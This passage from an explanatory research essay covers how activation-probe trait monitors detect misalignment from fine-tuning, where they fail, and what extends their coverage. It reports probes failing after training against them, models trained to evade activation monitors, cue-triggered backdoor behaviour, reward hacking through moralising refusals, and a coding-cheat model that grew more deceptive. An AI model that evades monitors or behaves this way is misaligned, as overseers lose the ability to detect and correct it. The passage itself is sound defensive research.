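| Harmful answers, 50 updates | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Harmful answers, 400 updates (one model) | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.83–0.87 |

With an AUROC of 0.30, the probe now did worse than guessing, tending to rate harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. Training still reduced the unwanted behaviour in both experiments, so a failed probe does not necessarily mean that the behaviour has persisted, but the developer can no longer use that probe to check.

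The original probe worked much better when the researchers used its score only as a reward. This kind of training changes which answers the model tends to write, but does not directly adjust its activations to improve the score. The original probe kept an accuracy of 0.87 to 0.90 for the forbidden file and an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86 for harmful answers. In one run with another reward for harmlessness, the harmfulness direction turned by about 50 degrees and the original probe still worked, so rotation alone is not enough to explain the failures in the table.

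With much longer training on rewards, some models learned to write long moralising passages or repeat refusals, which scored as harmless but were of little use. Fel and colleagues leave open whether their mostly favourable results would hold for frontier models and longer training runs.

Refitting a probe also requires new labelled examples. Without them, a developer who sees a low reading from the old probe might not be able to tell whether the model has improved or the probe has stopped working. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) cites research reporting that models can be trained so that activation monitors miss what they were built to detect.

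### Keeping some measures out of training

A developer who trains on some readings should keep other measures out of the training objective, because how well they can assess the model afterwards depends on the measures they did not train on. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that some measures are more useful for training and others are better held back.

Suppose the developer in the invented model penalises changes in only the harmlessness reading and uses the sycophancy reading just for monitoring. The shortest change that raises permissiveness by 3 without moving the harmlessness reading is (4, 3, 0). This change raises the sycophancy reading by 1.8, the same as without the penalty, so the developer can still detect it.

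But the old alarm rule does not trigger, because it relies on the two readings changing together. With harmlessness unchanged, it predicts only 4 percent misaligned answers, below the 6 percent alarm line. The developer would need to recalibrate the rule on runs that used the penalty, or check the reserved reading separately.

A reserved measure is also less useful if it closely resembles the penalised one. If two trait directions nearly coincide, keeping the reading on one low will also keep the other mostly low. Behavioural tests are a more independent check, particularly if they include the kinds of task where the model might behave differently.

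A measure outside the training objective can still influence training if developers act on it. Anthropic, for example, fixed training problems that it found by monitoring latents. A developer might also discard every run that sets off an alarm and keep the first one that passes. This puts less pressure on the measure than training against it, because it only selects among models that training has already produced.

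*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates the distinction with a search for a French speaker. If someone asks strangers to translate a phrase into French, the first to succeed probably speaks French. If they advertise a million-pound prize for translating it, people who don't speak French will use a translation program.

Selection can still work badly if aligned models are rare. In the post's example, 1 percent of models are aligned, and an aligned model is twice as likely to pass the test as a misaligned one. Only about 2 percent of the models that pass would be aligned. With the seven-trait monitor's best error rates, about 35 percent would be aligned, or about 98 percent if half the models were aligned to begin with.

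Repeated attempts also increase the chance that the monitor misses a dangerous run. If every run were dangerous and the monitor missed 1.8 percent of them independently, there would be about a 30 percent chance that at least one of 20 runs would pass. It makes sense to decide before training starts which measures will be used to guide training, which to choose between runs, and which only as a final check. If the developer changes the training in response to the final check, the next version needs a new final check.

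## What coverage can be guaranteed, and what extends it?

A developer can make two firm claims about a fixed trait set. If training shifts the average activation along the measured directions by more than the noise, the readings will change. The error rate measured on test runs should also hold for new runs of the same kind. Neither claim covers every character a model could acquire, and no finite list of traits can. Developers can close some of the gaps with other methods, such as comparing the model before and after training without a list of traits, or testing its behaviour with cues from the training data.

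### The geometric claim

The readings are the entries of s = DᵀΔh, where Δh is the change in the average activation and the columns of D are the trait directions. If no direction is an exact combination of the others, the readings can all stay at zero only when Δh has no part inside the span. The trait set therefore registers every change inside the span, though it may register some of them weakly. The weakest case sets a minimum:

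|s| ≥ √λ × (length of the part of Δh inside the span)

Here |s| is the length of the drift vector before scaling, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix, the matrix of cosines between the directions. For two directions with cosine c, λ equals 1 − |c|.

Suppose repeating a harmless run with a new random seed changes the invented model's drift vector by up to 0.3. The two directions have a cosine of −0.48, so λ is 0.52 and √λ is about 0.72. Any change whose component inside the span is longer than about 0.42 units (0.3/0.72) will move the readings by more than a new seed does. If the cosine were 0.95, that component would have to be longer than about 1.34 units. A developer can compute λ for any trait set before training starts, but needs a few repeated runs to measure the noise level.

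The claim covers only the average over the chosen prompts, at one layer and one token position. It implies nothing about the residual change, later layers or other prompts. Even inside the span, it implies only that the readings will move. Whether the alarm goes off depends on the calibrated rule, which may classify that pattern of readings as harmless.

### The statistical claim

A measured error rate applies to new fine-tuning runs if they come from the same population as the calibration and test runs. In practice, this means the runs use the same model and training method, and a similar range of data.

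The four dangerous checkpoints that the seven-trait monitor missed in the main test by Nghiem and colleagues were in the four runs where the alarm came late, so the monitor eventually flagged all 24 runs that became dangerous. If it misses a share p of all dangerous runs, and the runs are independent, its chance of flagging all 24 is (1 − p)²⁴. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

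p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 12 percent

A perfect record on 24 independent runs is therefore compatible with missing nearly one run in eight. This bound is calculated from the study's counts and does not appear in the paper.

The 24 runs are not independent, because they come from four models, each trained three times on each of two datasets. The bound depends heavily on what counts as an independent case.

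| Independent case | Number of cases | 95% upper bound on the share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | 24 | 12% |
| Combination of model and dataset | 8 | 31% |
| Dataset | 2 | 78% |

A developer who repeats training on similar data with a new seed can reasonably use a figure near the top of the table. For a new kind of harmful data, the bottom row is more appropriate. Even that row assumes that the two datasets are a random sample of all the harmful data a developer might encounter, but both datasets come from earlier research on emergent misalignment.

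The errors under full fine-tuning are a good reason to count datasets and models instead of runs. When Nghiem and colleagues tested the monitor on full fine-tuning runs, it missed 83 dangerous checkpoints, 53 of which came from two of the twelve combinations of model and dataset: Qwen trained on risky financial advice and Llama trained on number sequences. Every model had stayed safe when trained on the number sequences with LoRA, but full fine-tuning on them gave Llama an average misalignment rate of 9.3 percent.

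The paper gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.6 percent for the share of dangerous checkpoints missed in the main test. The interval comes from repeatedly resampling whole runs, which accounts for the similarity between checkpoints in the same run but not between runs on the same dataset. It is therefore probably too narrow for predictions about new datasets.

The monitor's record is also worse when the reckless sports stories are included. Two of the Qwen runs on those stories ended above the 6 percent danger line, and the monitor flagged only one of them at its last checkpoint. Its prediction for the other was just below the line.

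To claim with 95 percent confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 5 percent of dangerous cases, a developer would need to test it on 59 independent cases without a miss. Claiming that it misses fewer than 1 percent would take 299. Testing this many would be a lot of work if each case had to be a different harmful dataset. Nghiem and colleagues used eight datasets in their detection experiments, and not all of them were harmful.

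A monitor can also have a low overall error rate and still fail completely on a rare kind of change. If one dangerous run in 50 involves a trait that the readings do not register, a monitor that misses all of those runs and catches the rest has a miss rate of only 2 percent.

### Why no finite list covers every character

Measuring enough independent directions to span the whole activation space, 4,096 in Llama, would guarantee that the readings register any change in the average activation at the measured layer. But the readings would also change whenever the model learned something harmless, such as medical vocabulary. To tell harmful changes from harmless ones, the developer needs calibration runs with known behaviour, and these are also a finite list.

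Conditional misalignment shows that the prompts are a separate limit, because a monitor can test only a small share of possible conversations. Suppose a model becomes malicious only when the prompt contains a particular string of 12 random letters. There are about 95 quadrillion such strings, so a million random guesses would have about a one in 95 billion chance of including the right one. If the change has no effect without the string, the readings on all other prompts stay the same.

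Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such a clean separation by accident, but the readings cannot rule it out, so they cannot guarantee coverage of every possible character. For that guarantee, a developer would also have to assume something about how training changes models, for example that harmful training always moves a model towards characters it could already play. The persona selection model gives some reason to expect this, but it is a hypothesis that experiments could refute.

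Longer lists still help, but the number of trait pairs to test grows quickly. Zeng and colleagues limited their general set to 19 traits partly to keep this testing manageable. Those 19 traits give 171 pairs, whereas the 240 traits that Lu and colleagues used would give 28,680. The smaller set combines known failures such as sycophancy and hallucination with the Big Five and traits common in research on role-playing.

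Lu and colleagues automated much of the work by having a frontier model write five pairs of opposed system prompts for each trait. They still had to generate and score at least 2,400 answers per trait, or 576,000 in total. They also required scores to differ clearly between opposed prompts, which ruled out any trait the model would not display when prompted.

More readings also create more chances for false alarms. If each reading independently had a 1 percent chance of flagging a safe checkpoint, seven readings would together flag 6.8 percent of safe checkpoints, and 240 would flag 91 percent. A single rule that combines the readings can avoid this, but fitting one to 240 readings takes far more calibration data than fitting one to seven.

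### An alarm on the residual change

The monitor already records the whole average activation, so a developer can add an alarm for the part that the trait directions leave out. Engineers do something similar in chemical plants, where the readings from hundreds of sensors normally rise and fall together. They apply PCA to data from normal operation, keep the main components and track two numbers. Hotelling's T² measures how far the plant has moved along those components, relative to its normal variation. Q (the squared prediction error) is the squared length of the part of the readings that those components leave out. A leak that lowers the pressure without the usual change in temperature might barely affect T² but raise Q.

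For a trait monitor, the two numbers would be

T² = (s − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (s − m) and Q = |r|²

where s contains the trait readings, r is the residual change, and m and S are the mean and covariance of the readings in harmless runs.

Suppose that in harmless runs of the invented model, each reading averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the correlation between them is −0.5. The table compares the late checkpoint from the first section with the change that left both readings at zero.

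| Change in activation | Harmlessness reading | Sycophancy reading | T² | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3, 0) | −2.4 | +1.8 | 25 | 2.7 |
| (1.6, 1.2, −0.9) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |

If Q never exceeded 1 in harmless runs, the second change would set off the residual alarm even though the trait readings stayed the same.

The difficulty is choosing the limit for Q. If a developer sets it at the highest value seen in n harmless runs, and the new run is also harmless and of the same kind, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/(n + 1). Keeping that chance to 5 percent would therefore take 19 harmless runs, and keeping it to 1 percent would take 99. T² also needs several runs, because with seven readings, S has no inverse unless there are at least eight runs.

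The harmless runs also have to resemble the new one in subject, length and training method. Harmless training can move activations a long way, as training on safety-conscious sports stories did in Llama. A limit set using mathematics runs would probably flag harmless training on medical texts because the subject is different. Nghiem and colleagues did not test a residual alarm, and their closest baseline, total drift, missed about a quarter of the dangerous checkpoints.

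The developer also has to check that the reference runs are harmless. When Mistral was trained on school mathematics, the supposedly harmless control, its misalignment rate was above 6 percent at nine checkpoints.

A residual alarm takes almost no extra computation once the reference runs exist. But it detects only that something unlisted has changed at the measured layer on the measured prompts, and most such changes may be harmless. It seems better suited to deciding when to investigate than whether to stop training.

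### Comparing the models without a list

To find out what an unlisted change is, a developer can compare the model before and after training and interpret the difference. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes a method that needs neither a trait list nor the training data. Both models process 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. At each of the first five tokens, the researchers average the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations. They then interpret these average differences in two ways:

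- They insert the difference into the model while it processes a simple prompt, and record which words it predicts next. This technique is called Patchscope.
- They add the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 unrelated requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the predicted words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". When steered with the difference, the model wrote about tripling risk and high-growth stocks in reply to an unrelated request.

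An automated agent based on GPT-5 received these results and could send up to five prompts to both models. It identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of 33 models. The best agent without the activation results did so for only 39 percent, even with 50 prompts.

These figures measure how well the agent identified the training, not whether it identified a new character. For the six of the 33 models that were emergently misaligned, an agent could pass by recognising the subject, such as medicine, without noticing that the advice was bad. Using only the activation results, the agent reliably detected bad training data or odd behaviour in three of the six. A developer who has the training data already knows its subject, so the method is more useful to someone who has downloaded someone else's model.

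The method also works best on narrow training. More realistic training on a specialised field left weaker traces that the researchers could still partly detect. They found little or no trace after broad training of the kind that produces chat models.

Sparse autoencoders can describe the difference in more detail. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared versions of GPT-4o using a dictionary of 2.1 million latents learned from ordinary pre-training text. They kept the 1,000 latents whose average activity had risen most, then used steering to narrow them to ten, a search similar to the one in BLOCK-EM.

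The strongest latent was the "toxic persona" that Marks and colleagues cite, which a list containing "evil" might have covered. But several of the others concerned sarcasm, including one that was most active on long passages of satirical bad advice, and few developers would have thought to put sarcastic advice on a list of safety traits. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend illegal acts more often without making it less accurate, while steering with a satire latent could make it give false answers.

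The toxic persona latent rose substantially when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, a level at which the standard test still showed no misalignment. Mild misalignment appeared on that test only with about 25 percent incorrect health advice or 75 percent insecure code. The latent also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored zero on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive according to other tests. A latent chosen for one kind of misalignment can therefore sometimes help detect another.

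The search depended on prompts already known to elicit the bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues also tried ranking the latents using only the training data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the 100 that rose most, so a developer could have found them by interpreting each one. But the developer would need some behaviour to test for before steering tests could show which latents matter. The researchers leave open how well the method would work for unknown misbehaviour, and describe their case as relatively easy because the misalignment was already known, easy to reproduce and probably one of the largest changes in the model.

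Interpreting the latents also takes work. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) designs the comparison so that shifts caused only by the subject of the training cancel out. For each subject, the researchers then take the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most, and select among them by hand. They prioritize latents whose descriptions involve jailbreaks, toxicity, manipulation or mockery, and weakened latents for refusal, safety guidance or empathy.

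These priorities are also a list of traits, applied after the comparison instead of before it. A latent for nineteenth-century speech or for mentions of goblins could become much more active and still not be selected. Open-ended comparison extends coverage to changes that someone would recognise as important on seeing them, but not to every change.

### Discovering traits from behaviour

Developers can also look for traits in a model's behaviour without naming them first. They might have the model hold several thousand varied conversations, ask it the same questions about its conduct at the end of each, and use factor analysis to find answers that tend to change together. Each factor is a candidate trait, and could be something that human personality tests do not measure directly, such as how much the model lectures its users. The developers could then extract a direction for that trait by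 contrasting conversations that score high and low on the factor.

This helps when a list of traits is based too heavily on human psychology, but the questions still limit which traits can be found. A questionnaire with no item about self-preservation cannot reveal a self-preservation factor. Rare tendencies are also hard to find. A tendency that appears in one conversation in 1,000 would show up only two or three times in 2,500, too few to establish which other answers it correlates with.

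The method is also limited to traits that vary in the model under study, so running it on the original model's conversations would miss a disposition that only fine-tuning creates. Hunter and colleagues' factor analysis avoided this problem by comparing fine-tuned models, but only on traits they had already chosen. A developer could combine the two approaches by giving a broad questionnaire to many fine-tuned models. This would require many training runs, but developers who already need such runs for calibration could reuse them.

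### Behavioural tests with cues from the training data

Trait readings, residual alarms and open-ended comparisons can all miss a change that appears only when the prompt contains a certain cue. A developer with the training data can search it for possible cues, including subjects, answer formats, system prompts and unusual phrases. The developer then adds each cue to ordinary questions, as Dubiński and colleagues did with fish and Python code, and grades the answers.

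The number of answers needed depends on how often the cue produces bad behaviour. If it does so with probability q, the chance of seeing at least one bad answer in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The model trained on fish recipes gave misaligned answers to the fishing-trip question 8.7 percent of the time, so a developer would need 33 answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. For the model trained on insecure code and then on harmless data, the rate with the coding prompt was only 0.41 percent, and the developer would need about 730 answers. Testing 20 cues at that lower rate would take about 14,600 graded answers, so it makes sense for only a few checkpoints, such as the one intended for release.

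The same calculation gives an upper bound when the tests find no misaligned answers. If none of 299 independent answers with a given cue is misaligned, the rate with that cue and those questions is below 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. This bound is on behaviour, so it does not depend on which traits the developer listed or how well the directions match those traits, but it holds only for the cues and questions tested.

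The developer can also take trait readings on these prompts without generating answers. They should average the readings separately for each cue, so that a shift on one cue isn't diluted by the others. But an alarm rule calibrated on neutral prompts may not suit prompts that contain code or mention fish, so the rule needs to be recalibrated for them. Without that, the readings are most useful for deciding which cues to test more thoroughly.

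Anyone who downloads a model without its training data has to guess the cues. An open-ended comparison can help, because it often identifies the subject of the training. If it turns up the words "stocks" and "investments", for example, they could test the model with financial prompts.

When the training data is available, cue tests are probably the best of these supplements to a trait monitor if a developer can add only one. They cover a gap that adding more directions would not close, and they measure the behaviour that matters. Residual alarms and open-ended comparisons are more useful when the developer does not know what to test for.

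### A worked statement of scope

A monitoring report should describe the monitor's coverage in enough detail for a reader to judge whether a new training run falls within it. The table does this for the Llama 3.1 8B monitor, based on the experiments by Nghiem and colleagues.

| Item | Scope |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned version, as released |
| Traits | Honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy, confidence |
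| Directions | Extracted once from the starting model, using five system prompts per pole and 30 questions |
| Layer and token | Layer 14 of 32, last input token |
| Prompts | 115 in total: 25 each on technical, ethical, emotional and casual subjects, and 15 that apply pressure; no cues taken from the training data |
| Training method | Supervised fine-tuning with rank-16 LoRA on the query and value matrices; 1,000 examples, two passes, a checkpoint every ten steps |
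| Definition of danger | More than 6 percent of gradable answers to 72 general questions score below 30 out of 100 for alignment; refusals, code and incoherent answers do not count |
| Calibration runs | 12 runs: three each on insecure code, a mostly harmless mixture with some harmful compliance, bad medical advice and school mathematics |
| Test results | The monitor flagged all nine runs that became dangerous, on three datasets; its three false alarms in the main test came shortly before the runs crossed the danger line |
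| 95% upper bound on dangerous runs missed | 28 percent if the nine runs are independent; 63 percent if only the three datasets are |
| Known failures | It missed 85 percent of dangerous checkpoints on bad medical advice when calibration left that dataset out, and 35 dangerous checkpoints under full fine-tuning |
| Known blind spots | Unlisted traits that do not overlap with the seven; changes after layer 14; behaviour that needs an untested cue; models misaligned from the start |
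| Outside the tested scope | Reinforcement learning; training that penalises the readings |

Of the nine dangerous runs in the table, six are from the main test and three are on the reckless sports stories. The upper bounds, calculated from these counts, are higher than the earlier 12 percent because each uses only one model's runs. Each model has its own prediction rule, so a report on Llama should use only Llama's runs.

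The definition of danger deserves as much attention as the trait list. The grading excludes answers that consist of code, so the results do not show whether the monitor would detect a model that behaves well in conversation but writes insecure programs. A developer planning to use the model for coding would need a separate test.

If a new run fits this description and sets off no alarm, the report could state that the monitor detected no sign of the broad misalignment it was calibrated for. It should not conclude that the model's character is unchanged. If the developer also ran cue tests, the report should list each cue, the number of answers graded and the resulting upper bound. It should also list any open-ended comparisons, who or what interpreted the differences, and which kinds of difference they treated as important.
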